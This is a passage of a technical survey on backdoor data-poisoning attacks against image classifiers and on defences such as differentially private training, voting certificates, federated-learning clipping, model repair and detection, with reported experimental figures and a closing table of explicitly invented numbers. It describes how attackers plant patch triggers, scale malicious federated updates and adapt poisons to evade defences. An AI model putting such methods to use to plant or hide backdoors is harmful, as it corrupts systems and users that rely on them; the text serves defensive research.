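This form applies when the loss cannot be negative. With *k* = 75 and ε = 1, the right-hand side is practically zero, so the attacker could succeed completely without violating the bound. The bound is therefore too weak to show whether DP-SGD works against 75 patched images, which has to be tested by experiment.

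### Experiments with private training

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, proposed gradient shaping, which means limiting the size of poisoned gradients and making their direction more like that of clean ones. They tested it using DP-SGD. They were motivated partly by an experiment with a patch backdoor, in which they took a network already trained on Fashion-MNIST and continued training it with added poisoned images, equal to 1% of the training set. These images had a white square in the corner and the label "coat". At first their gradients were much larger than those of the clean images, but the difference shrank as the network learned the trigger, which agrees with the fading push in the logistic example.

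Hong and colleagues tested the defence itself on other attacks. One slightly changes correctly labelled examples so that the model misclassifies a chosen test example. With a single poisoned image on CIFAR-10, clipping and noise together cut the attack's success rate from 50% to about 21%, and the model lost about 15% of its accuracy. Attacks with several poisoned examples were much harder to stop because, they explain, clipping limits each poisoned gradient but not their sum. On a set of shopping records, even the tightest clipping left the success rate above 94%, although the attacker needed about five poisoned examples on average instead of one. Adding noise brought the rate down to 7%, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy.

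Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) later tested mislabelled patches directly in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* They pasted a 4-by-4 patch on 2,500 images, half of one CIFAR-10 class, and gave them the label of another class. They measured success only on triggered images from the original class. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 98.1% of these images, and clean accuracy was 91.2%.

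The defences worked best with fewer poisoned samples. With 500 patched images, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the attack's success rate at or below 1%, with a clean accuracy of 88.7%. ALIBI, which adds noise only to the labels, did slightly better, with 89.5% accuracy and less than half the training time. The group bound cannot explain either result, since 500 poisoned samples at ε = 2 give a factor of $e^{1000}$.

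This looks like a success, with accuracy falling by less than three points, but DP-SGD failed against the checkerboard patches in Gao and colleagues' tests, which used the same number of mislabelled images. The most likely reason for the difference is that Razmi and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final layers. Those layers need little training to sort photographs into ten classes, so the model can tolerate noise, and the rest of the network never adapts to the patch. A network trained from scratch under DP-SGD has to learn ordinary features from clipped, noisy gradients, and a fixed patch may be easier to learn than those features. Razmi and colleagues suggest something similar for one of their own settings, in which a small step size, tight clipping and heavy noise left the attack strong. Their attack also differed from Gao and colleagues' in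 using a single source class.

The results for DP-SGD therefore depend heavily on the training setup, and also on the patch. Geiping and colleagues' modified version of DP-SGD weakened a backdoor that used a noise patch but strengthened one that used a logo. A developer has some reason to expect protection from DP-SGD when fine-tuning a trusted pretrained network, but little when training from scratch.

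Razmi and colleagues got their best overall results with PATE, which trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and uses their votes to label the training data for a final "student" model. PATE normally adds noise to the votes for privacy, but it resisted the backdoor best without noise. Leaving out images on which too few teachers agreed, for example fewer than 180 out of 200, also helped. Patched images tend to divide the teachers, so this rule filters the student's training data, although training the teachers separately involves no filtering.

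### Voting over separate models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use a vote without that filter and prove how many changes to the training data it can withstand:

1. Assign each training image to one of *k* parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the image. They add up its pixel values, divide by *k* and use the remainder.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show the test image to all *k* models and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.

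Adding or removing a training image changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. The other images stay in the same parts because the rule that assigns them does not depend on the number or order of the images.

Suppose there are 250 models, and a test image gets 160 votes for "cat", 60 for "truck" and 30 for other classes. In the worst case, each inserted image makes one model switch from "cat" to "truck", which narrows the gap by two votes. After 49 insertions, "cat" still leads by 111 to 109. After 50, the two classes tie at 110. The certificate, meaning the number of changes that provably cannot alter the answer, is therefore 50 if "cat" wins ties and 49 if it does not. In general it is

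$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class and the term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ accounts for ties.

This is fewer than the 75 poisoned images that are enough to backdoor a model with ordinary training. The gap is wider if the attacker alters existing images instead of adding copies, because an altered image counts under the theorem as one removal and one insertion. A certificate of 50 therefore covers only 25 altered images.

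An attack with 75 images could still fail. Each of the 250 models trains on about 200 images, and at least 175 of the models would train on no added images. To win the vote, the attacker would need about 50 models to change their answer after training on one or two patched images each. That seems unlikely, but the theorem has to cover the most damaging image possible. With 2,500 patched images, each model would train on about ten, or 5% of its data, because splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned samples per model but not their share.

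A vote of 160 to 60 is also much better than usual on CIFAR-10. When Levine and Feizi used 250 models, each model was only 35.2% accurate on average, so the correct class would receive about 88 votes on average. The table gives the number of insertions or deletions against which they could certify at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Certified changes | Clean accuracy of the vote |
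|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

Using more models raises the largest possible certificate, which is half the number of models. But each model then trains on less data, and on CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain. The guarantee is useful for handwritten digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples, but very weak for photographs.

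Levine and Feizi also have a version for attackers who can change only labels. Every model learns from all the images without their labels, which makes accuracy much higher. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 models, accuracy is 89.0% and half of the test images are certified against 392 changed labels. The guarantee does not cover patch attacks, because they change the images as well. It also does not cover the label-flipping attack described earlier, which changes 3% of the labels, or 1,500.

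*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the certificates by dividing the data more finely and using each piece in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when used with the most data-efficient learning method. Large gains would then have to come from models that learn well from few examples.

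### When the test image carries the trigger

A patch backdoor changes both the training data and the test image, but the certificate covers only changes to the training data. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) explains that, for a backdoor attack, the certified input is the test image with the trigger on it. The defender therefore has to count the votes for the cat image with the patch, because a certificate for the same image without the patch does not apply to it.

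If the patched cat gets 160 votes for "cat" and 60 for "truck", the defender knows that up to 49 or 50 insertions or deletions in the training set did not affect the answer. This holds even if the models were trained on poisoned data, because the theorem also guarantees that undoing that many changes would not alter the result.

The certificate guarantees the answer that the models would have given after training on clean data. That answer can still be wrong, because a patch might fool those models too, for example by covering the cat's head. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the necessary assumption that the altered test image would not fool the models unless the attacker had also poisoned the training data. This is reasonable for a few pixels in a corner but less so for a large patch. *FullCert* (2024) provides a certificate that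 covers changes to both the training data and the test image.

Certified accuracies such as those in the table are measured on ordinary test images. To learn how well the method protects against a particular patch, a researcher would have to paste that patch onto the test images and count the votes again.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of them. Each of these participants trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the change in the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

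In federated learning, the server cannot filter the training images because it never receives them. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the participants' updates, so the server cannot inspect individual updates. Defences that limit influence therefore suit federated learning.

Federated learning also gives the attacker more power. A malicious participant can patch and mislabel any share of its own images, and it can change its update before sending it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who trains a backdoored model and multiplies the update to offset the averaging. If 30 participants have equal amounts of data and the server applies the average in full, multiplying by 30 practically replaces the shared model with the attacker's.

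Update clipping prevents this. If $\Delta_i$ is the update from participant *i*, the server uses

$$\frac{\Delta_i}{\max\!\big(1,\;\lVert\Delta_i\rVert/M\big)}$$

which leaves short updates alone and shrinks longer ones to length *M*. With 30 participants and *M* = 3, one participant can move the average by at most 0.1.

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, even with an attacker in every round. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself but helped when they also added a little noise. However, the attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s, without adding a pixel pattern. Honest participants could hold correctly labelled 7s by the same writers, so their updates could work against the backdoor. With a patch backdoor, honest participants have no images with the trigger, so their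 data doesn't directly train the model to ignore it.

Wang and colleagues replied in 2020 with *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*, which used rare inputs as triggers. Honest participants are also unlikely to have these inputs.

### Clipping and robust averaging against a patch

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed 5-by-5 patch on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them malicious. The server chose ten participants at random in each round, so each round included one attacker on average. Each attacker patched 20 of every 64 training images. In a second experiment, all the attackers took part in a single round and scaled up their updates.

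The researchers also tried several kinds of robust averaging, which are less sensitive to extreme values than the ordinary average. The median takes the middle value for each model setting. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum keeps only the update that lies closest to its neighbours. The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

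| Server's method | Attackers take part repeatedly | One round with scaled-up updates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Clipping completely stopped the scaled-up attack but barely affected the one in which the attacker took part repeatedly. That attacker doesn't need large updates, because small ones in the same direction add up over the rounds. The effects of patched images add up in the same way under DP-SGD. Clipping did not weaken the rare-input attack from the 2020 reply, which succeeded 46.6% of the time with ordinary averaging and 46.8% with clipping.

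The median and the trimmed mean failed against the patient attack because its updates were not extreme. Participants have different data, so honest updates vary a lot, and a moderately poisoned update falls within their range. The trimmed mean even appears to help the attacker, but this may be due to the server's step size. Dao and colleagues fixed the step size at 0.1 for the defences that use one, and found smaller steps slow the attack.

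Krum had the opposite pattern. It mostly avoided the patient attackers, but it often chose a malicious update in the single-round attack, when the scaled-up updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another. A server that uses only one of these methods is therefore still vulnerable to one of the two attacks.

The number of malicious participants matters as much as the method. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) found in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* that going from one attacker to four raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 by about 35 points when there was no defence. Earlier work had credited much of this gain to having each attacker train on a different piece of the trigger. Splitting the usual compact trigger among the same four attackers made almost no difference by the end of the attack. Splitting helped when the pieces were in the four corners of the image.

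### Rejecting updates

A server can also try to identify malicious updates and exclude them. This is outlier detection again, applied to participants instead of images. It is not strictly a filtering defence, because it never identifies a poisoned sample, but it still depends on identifying the malicious updates. Clipping does not, because it applies the same rule to every update.

If the server rejects every update longer than *M* and the attacker knows *M*, the attacker will send one just short enough to pass. Sun and colleagues therefore treat this kind of rejection as equivalent to clipping. Other methods compare the updates' directions or their distances from one another, and are harder to evade by shortening an update.

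Lian and colleagues compared clipping with three such methods on CIFAR-10, where four of the 100 participants were malicious. Multi-Krum keeps several updates that lie close together. FLAME groups similar updates, drops the outliers, then clips the rest and adds noise. FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from a small set of trusted images. In a separate calibration run without a defence, the attack succeeded 83.8% of the time.

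| Server's method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | 71.5% | 86.6% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 84.5% | 5.2% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 81.5% | 21.8% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 86.5% | 63.5% |

Clipping did badly here partly because the attackers did not enlarge their updates. Lian and colleagues set the limit at the median length of an honest update, so clipping shrank a malicious update of ordinary length only slightly or not at all. More noise might have helped, but the researchers chose a level that reduced accuracy by less than one point.

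Rejecting updates worked much better in this comparison, but it is not reliable. In Dao and colleagues' tests, FLAME detected only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time. About 96% of the updates FLAME rejected were honest. Multi-Krum did well again, with the attack succeeding only 12.2% of the time, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. Such methods can also exclude honest participants whose data are unusual.

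Secure aggregation rules out any method that needs to see individual updates. Clipping is easier to combine with it, because participants can shorten their own updates before encrypting them. A malicious participant could skip clipping, so the server needs a cryptographic proof that each hidden update is within the size limit. Sun and colleagues note that such proofs exist, but in 2019 making them efficient enough was still an open problem.

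## Why an easily detected attack is the right test, and when it is not

An attacker gains nothing by making a malicious update look ordinary when the server cannot inspect individual updates. The same is true of training images that nobody inspects. The attacker can therefore use whichever attack works best, even if it would be obvious on inspection.

### The argument as an inequality

Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of attacks within the attacker's budget, which limits how many training examples the attacker can change and what they can change about them. Let *S(a, T)* be the success rate of attack *a* against training method *T*. An attacker who can choose any attack in $\mathcal A$ achieves the maximum of *S(a, T)* over $\mathcal A$.

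Now suppose the defender runs a detector on the data and discards every attack it catches. If $\mathcal U$ is the set of attacks that escape, the attacker has to choose from $\mathcal U$, which is part of $\mathcal A$. Therefore

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal U}S(a,T)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal A}S(a,T)$$

Suppose that under some training method a mislabelled patch succeeds on 95% of triggered images, and the best attack that the detector misses succeeds on 40%. A defender faces a 40% success rate with the detector and 95% without it. A researcher who tests the method only with stealthy attacks will report 40% in both cases. The two rates can also be equal, if the most effective attack is stealthy, so a stealthy test does not always understate the danger.

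Real filters remove individual training examples, not whole attacks. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) describes a filter as a feasible set. The defender trains only on the examples inside the set, and an attacker who knows the filter looks for the most harmful examples that still fall inside it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang studied attacks that raise a classifier's overall error, not backdoors. Their filter discarded examples too far from the centre of their class. When it used the true centres, no attack they tried pushed the error of a linear classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s above 4%, even after adding 30% poisoned data. When it had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%.

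The inequality does not cover this second case, in which the poisoned samples change the filter as well as the model. It also rests on the assumption that filtering does no harm. A filter that removes clean images and keeps poisoned ones, as spectral signatures can when most of a class is poisoned, may leave the defender worse off than no filter.

### A patch gives only a lower bound

Any particular patch attack *p* is one member of $\mathcal A$, so

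$$S(p,T)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal A}S(a,T)$$

If the patch succeeds, the defence has failed. If the patch fails, some other attack within the same budget may still succeed.

Steinhardt and colleagues could narrow this gap because their method also computes an approximate upper bound on the damage. For the 1s and 7s with the true centres, the bound was 7%, not far above the 4% their attacks achieved. Nobody has a comparably tight bound for patch backdoors in deep networks trained on photographs. For those networks, the voting certificates cover only a handful of changed images.

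Research on attacks that alter images only at test time has the same problem. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that robustness measured with a strong attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, because the attack may have missed inputs that break the model. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, add that an attack's strength depends on the defence. Their check for attacks that are too weak modifies the defended model so that a successful attack certainly exists, then runs the original evaluation on the modified model. If the evaluation doesn't find a successful attack, its earlier failure to break the defence is little evidence that the defence works. The evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this check.

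The closest equivalent to Zimmermann and colleagues' check for a patch is to try it on an undefended model. A patch that fails there cannot test a defence. Passing this test is weaker evidence than passing theirs, because a patch can work well on an undefended model and still be a poor choice against a particular defence.

### Too much poison and too little

An attacker can make a backdoor more or less conspicuous by changing the number of poisoned samples. In *Pick your Poison*, Nils Lukas and Florian Kerschbaum argue that this forces a trade-off, because more poisoned samples make a backdoor harder to remove from the trained model but easier to detect. They define each property with a game.

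The robustness game measures what is left of the attack after the defender has done everything possible:

1. The defender collects *n* clean images and *m* poisoned ones.
2. The defender may filter or alter the data, then trains a model on it.
3. The defender repairs the model with *r* trusted images, and may also change how it processes images in use.
4. The score is the average of clean accuracy minus attack success rate.

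Clean accuracy has to be part of the score because a defender can always remove a backdoor by erasing the model's weights.

In the detectability game, one model trains on data with poisoned samples and another on clean data. The detector receives one of the two models, chosen by a coin flip, along with *r* trusted images, and has to tell whether the model has a backdoor. In the experiments, detectability is the probability that a backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

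Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector improves on Neural Cleanse, an older tool that searches a trained model for a possible trigger. Neural Cleanse often finds a pattern that has nothing to do with the attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, it produced one that looked like an aeroplane and made the model predict "airplane". Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector first repairs a copy of the model, then searches for a pattern that fools the original but not the repaired copy. This rules out many patterns that would fool any model.

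They varied the number of patched images, using a tiny picture of an apple as the trigger.

| Dataset and labels | Patched images | Attack success rate | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mismatched | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, mismatched | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, consistent | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, mismatched | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, mismatched | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

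With mismatched labels on CIFAR-10, detectability mostly levelled off once the attack worked almost every time. The attack was far easier to detect on ImageNet at a similar success rate. The ImageNet figures are less certain because the researchers could train only a few models for each setting.

They also compared the patch with five subtler attacks. The adaptive patch hides random parts of the pattern and leaves half of the patched images correctly labelled. The adaptive blend does the same with a faint picture laid over the whole image. The other three keep all labels correct and use an optimised faint pattern, a reflection, or a slight warping of the image. The table gives each attack's success rate, then its detectability.

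| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% / 0.76 | 97% / 0.97 |
| Adaptive patch | 100% / 0.73 | 75% / 1.00 |
| Adaptive blend | 94% / 0.65 | 56% / 0.95 |
| Optimised pattern | 98% / 0.68 | 46% / 0.55 |
| Reflection | 38% / 0.70 | 74% / 1.00 |
| Warping | 29% / 0.65 | 20% / 0.63 |

The first three attacks used 50 images on CIFAR-10 and 4,000 on ImageNet. The other three used 500 images on each dataset, and on ImageNet the researchers had to repeat those images fifty times during training for the attacks to work. The patch was the easiest attack to detect on CIFAR-10, but only by a small margin, and on ImageNet two of the subtler attacks were slightly easier to detect. So a tool that examines the model can easily detect an attack that a person would overlook in the data.

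We can infer little from these figures about how easy the poisoned *samples* are to find, because the detector never sees the training data. With five patched images, the detector does barely better than guessing, but a person who saw a cat labelled "truck" with an apple in the corner of the image could tell that something was wrong. Consistent labels make patched images look less suspicious in the data, but at a similar success rate they made the model easier to detect, probably because the attack needed 150 times as many images.

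Attackers keep the number of poisoned samples low to avoid detection. If nobody will examine the data or the model, an attacker can use the whole poisoning budget, so a few dozen patched images may be too easy a test for a defence that does not filter training data.

### Repairing a trained model

Lukas and Kerschbaum tested five ways of removing a backdoor after training. All of them start with a small set of trusted images:

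- Fine-tuning with weight decay trains the model further on the trusted images and penalises large weights.
- Fine-pruning is the typical repair described earlier, which removes the least active parts of the network before fine-tuning.
- Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to focus on the same parts of each image as the copy.
- Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger, pastes it on trusted images with their correct labels, and trains the model on them.
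- Pivotal tuning, the researchers' own method, changes the model's internal representations as much as possible while changing its weights as little as possible.

Pivotal tuning relies on the fact that someone who only poisons data can influence what a model learns but not how its weights encode it. A model without the backdoor should therefore exist close to the poisoned one. If $\tilde\theta$ are the poisoned model's weights, the method looks for new weights θ that minimise, on the trusted images,

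$$L_{\text{class}}(\theta)+\lambda_S\,L_{\text{sim}}(\theta,\tilde\theta)+\lambda_P\,\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert$$

The first term keeps the classifications correct. The second is high when the differences between classes point in similar directions in the old and new representations, or when different classes in the new model lie in similar directions. The third keeps the weights close to the old ones. The two λ values set the balance between the terms.

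The researchers stopped each repair before clean accuracy fell by more than two points, and counted a model as repaired if the attack success rate was at most 5%. The table shows the remaining success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the trusted images amounted to 1% of the training set (500 images for CIFAR-10).

| Repair method | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive blend, CIFAR-10 | Optimised pattern, CIFAR-10 | Patch, ImageNet |
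|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| Weight decay | 13% | 45% | 64% | 23% |
| Fine-pruning | 69% | 100% | 95% | 94% |
| Attention distillation | 98% | 100% | 95% | 69% |
| Neural Cleanse | 13% | 72% | 95% | 83% |
| Pivotal tuning | 3% | 0% | 1% | 20% |

The table shows why a patch gives only a lower bound on how well attacks can survive these defences, though each figure comes from a single run. None of these methods checks the training data, so an attacker can use a plain patch. But the adaptive blend, with the same 50 poisoned images, survived weight decay more than three times as often as the patch and Neural Cleanse more than five times as often. A defender who tested either method only with the patch would have thought it much safer than it was.

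The choice of settings may also have favoured the patch results. To tune each method, the researchers planted a BadNets patch in a model and kept the settings that removed it best. A real defender could do the same, but the patch is then used both to tune the defence and to test it.

Models trained on more poisoned samples were harder to repair. Pivotal tuning lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about one point when it repaired a backdoor from 10 mislabelled patched images, and by nearly two points when there were 2,000. On ImageNet, it needed 2.5% trusted data instead of 1% to bring every attack's success rate down to 5% or less.

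CLIP, a large model that links images with text, was harder still to repair. With 1% trusted data and a two-point limit on lost accuracy, pivotal tuning could not remove most of the backdoors, and some repairs would have lowered accuracy by up to eight points. The detector, however, reliably identified the backdoored CLIP models. Lukas and Kerschbaum found no ordinary data-poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair. They conclude that researchers have underestimated defences by studying detection and repair separately, though this offers little reassurance to a defender who only repairs.

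A low attack success rate straight after repair may not last. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that models repaired by the usual methods regained the backdoor after a few more passes of tuning, while models that had never had a backdoor did not acquire one. Models repaired with the real triggered images and correct labels also stayed safe, which suggests that the usual methods suppress a backdoor without removing it.

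### The case against visible patches

Several recent papers dismiss the patch because it is easy to find. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) calls BadNets "easily detected by manual inspection or simple filtering". Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, say that people can easily spot the patches, and that even subtler triggers remain detectable if the label contradicts the picture. Abbasi and colleagues recommend checking labels against images for mismatched-label attacks, and robust or certified training for consistent-label ones. If defenders follow that advice, robust training might never be needed against mislabelled images with patches.

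The broadest case comes from a review of 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues published in November 2025. About 73% of the papers relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet. The two most common attacks were BadNets and one that blends a picture into the whole image, both from 2017. None of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021. Only nine papers measured how stealthy their attacks were.

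Abad and colleagues also complain that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know about them, but by their own count, about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

Some of these criticisms apply to every kind of defence. For example, a result on handwritten digits may not hold for photographs, whether or not the defence filters training data. But the complaint about visible patches applies to tests of filters and not to tests of training methods that never examine the data, because stealth helps an attacker only if someone is looking for the poisoned examples.

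Abad and colleagues also object, on grounds unrelated to detection, that consistent-label attacks are more realistic. If the attacker cannot change labels, a mislabelled patch is not in $\mathcal A$, and testing with it would overstate the danger.

### What the review's own experiments show

Abad and colleagues tested fifteen defences against five attacks on four kinds of network and three datasets, poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of the training data. They used each defence with its default settings. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

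Their results without any defence show how dependable the old attack is. The table gives the range of average success rates across the four networks.

| Attack | Labels | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | Mismatched | 100% | 97–99% | 80–83% |
| Blended picture | Mismatched | 100% | 37–99% | 85–91% |
| Warping (WaNet) | Mismatched | 54–100% | 34–48% | 48–68% |
| Optimised pattern (AdvDoor) | Mismatched | 3–6% | 96–100% | 0% |
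| Narcissus | Consistent | 0% | 47–84% | 0–2% |

Narcissus, the newest of the five attacks, hardly ever worked on MNIST or ImageNet, so even a defence that did nothing would look perfect against it there. It failed on ImageNet partly because the target class holds only about 0.1% of the images, which limits how many it can poison. Only the patch succeeded at least 80% of the time, rounded to the nearest percentage point, on every dataset and network. That makes it a useful baseline for undefended training, although the blended picture did slightly better on ImageNet.

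The results with defences in place support the argument less well, because not every filter in the review stopped a visible patch. On CIFAR-100, BadNets still had a success rate of 93.8% after a filter called compatibility clustering was applied. Spectral signatures also did badly. After spectral filtering, the average success rate across the attacks was 41% at a poisoned share of 0.5%, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%.

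Small classes probably explain much of this, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. Poisoning 1% of the training set with mismatched labels adds about 500 images to the target class, which makes half of its images poisoned. At 5%, more than four fifths are poisoned. Spectral scores no longer distinguish the poisoned images at those shares, as in the earlier worked example. The attacks also become stronger with more poisoned samples, so the filter's failure does not explain all of the rise.

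On ImageNet, the filter Metasift had the best results. It looks for a clean subset of the training data, and it kept the success rates of the patch, blended-picture and warping attacks at or below 0.7%, with a clean accuracy of about 71%. Every other defence either failed to stop the attacks or ruined the model. On CIFAR-100, Metasift stopped Narcissus only by reducing clean accuracy below 10%.

The patch was often not the hardest test for defences that do not filter training data. On CIFAR-100, neural attention distillation and a training method in which the defender plants a harmless backdoor both cut the success rate of simple triggers such as the patch to 1% or less. But the average success rate across all attacks under these two defences was between 20% and 37%, depending on the poison budget, so other attacks must have succeeded much more often. Abad and colleagues single out Narcissus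 as an attack that evades such methods. Of the defences that did not ruin the model, Trap and Replace handled Narcissus best, with an attack success rate of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%.

Lukas and Kerschbaum got very different results for attention distillation, with the patch keeping a success rate of 98% on CIFAR-10. Much of the difference may be because they stopped the repair once it had lowered accuracy by two points, while Abad and colleagues set no such limit.

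So the review's experiments support keeping the patch as a test, but not using it alone. Abad and colleagues similarly recommend testing with simple attacks as well as stealthy and adaptive ones, because defences in these experiments failed against attacks that many would consider too simple.

### Defences built for small squares

A patch test is least informative when the defence was designed with that patch in mind. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* presents a defence that finds the part of an image with the most influence on the model's answer and covers it with a black square. On one transformer network, this cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 16.4%, while clean accuracy fell by only about two points. But the black square was exactly the size of the trigger, and the paper acknowledges that the defence assumes rough knowledge of that size. A larger pattern, or one spread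 over the image, would remain partly visible.

A similar tool, Februus, looks for an influential region of the image and removes it before classification. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) found Februus suitable only for patch-like triggers, because its method of locating triggers fails on patterns that cover or warp the whole image.

Both tools act on incoming images, but training and repair methods can be just as specialised. Geiping and colleagues found that training on noise patches protected a model much better against a noise patch than against a logo. Neural Cleanse assumes a small fixed pattern and, consistent with that assumption, reduced the patch to 13% in the repair table but left the optimised pattern at 95%. In such cases *S(p, T)* is low because the designer chose *T* to defeat *p*, and the maximum over other attacks may be barely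 lower than before.

The patch can also fail by accident. For example, random crops can cut up a pattern in one corner, which makes the defence look effective when the trigger was just badly placed.

### Adaptive attacks

The usual remedy for both problems is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built with knowledge of the defence, after the defence is completely specified, and limited only by the threat model, the agreed statement of what the attacker can know and do. If the designers change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a check that the adaptive attack does better than any other. If an off-the-shelf attack beats it, the researchers have probably not adapted it well.

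Both papers are about attacks at test time, and one of their recommendations needs changing for backdoors. *Obfuscated Gradients* suggests trying many attacks and counting the best one for each image. An attacker who poisons training data cannot do this, because it has to commit to one poisoned dataset before the model exists. The relevant figure is the highest average,

$$\max_a\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s(a,x_i)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_a\, s(a,x_i)$$

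where *s(a, x)* is 1 if attack *a* succeeds on test image *x* and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side, which takes the best attack for each image separately, can exceed anything a real attacker could achieve with one training run.

Geiping and colleagues observe that researchers have applied the principle less strictly to data poisoning than to attacks at test time. Of the attacks they tried against their own defence, the most effective used poisons prepared with a model already trained with that defence. Also running the defence while optimising the poisons weakened the attack, because the optimisation became too difficult. Knowing the defence therefore does not guarantee a stronger attack, and a failed adaptive attack gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

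Adapting an attack can also make it easier to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed a data-poisoning attack to survive pivotal tuning, and it kept a success rate of at least 35% even when the defender had 5% trusted data. Their detector found the attack easily, but that would not help a defender who relied on repair alone.

### Pipelines that do inspect their data

This argument assumes that nobody inspects the training data, but many developers do. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* points out that a victim who downloads images and labels them by hand can remove the mislabelled patched images. The attacker can then use only poisoned images whose labels match their content. A developer who labels data this way but tests only with mislabelled patched images will overestimate the risk and may lose accuracy for unnecessary protection.

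This matters more when judging a complete system than when judging one part of it. A training method that fails against patch attacks with mismatched labels may be adequate behind a good filter, but the filter then provides the protection, and someone who uses the method without a filter will not have it. Zhao and Lao found that two widely used filters were effective only against mismatched-label attacks. Behind such a filter, consistent-label attacks would be the more important test of the training method.

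Few filters remove every patched image, though, and Pan and colleagues showed that the few a filter misses can be enough for the backdoor to work. The training method used after filtering therefore still has to withstand mislabelled patched images, but fewer of them. A realistic test would be to poison the data, run the filter, and train on what remains.

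## Comparing filtering and non-filtering defences fairly

A developer choosing between a filter and a training method that leaves poisoned samples in the data needs results for both against the same attacks under the same conditions. The two kinds of defence tend to fail against different attacks, so the choice of attack can decide which looks better. The attack success rates in this table are invented.

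| Defence (invented figures) | Mislabelled patch | Stealthy attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2% | 80% | 80% |
| Robust training | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| Both together | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Researchers will recommend the filter if they test only the patch, and robust training if they test only the stealthy attack. An attacker who knows the defence will use whichever attack works best against it, so the highest figure in each row matters most. Robust training is better by that measure, which reverses the patch-only ranking, but neither defence is good.

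An average over attacks is less useful because it depends on which attacks the researcher includes. With one attack of each kind, the filter averages 41% and robust training 32.5%. With three similar patches and one stealthy attack, the filter averages 21.5% and robust training 46.3%, so the filter looks better. Adding near-copies of an attack barely changes the worst case.

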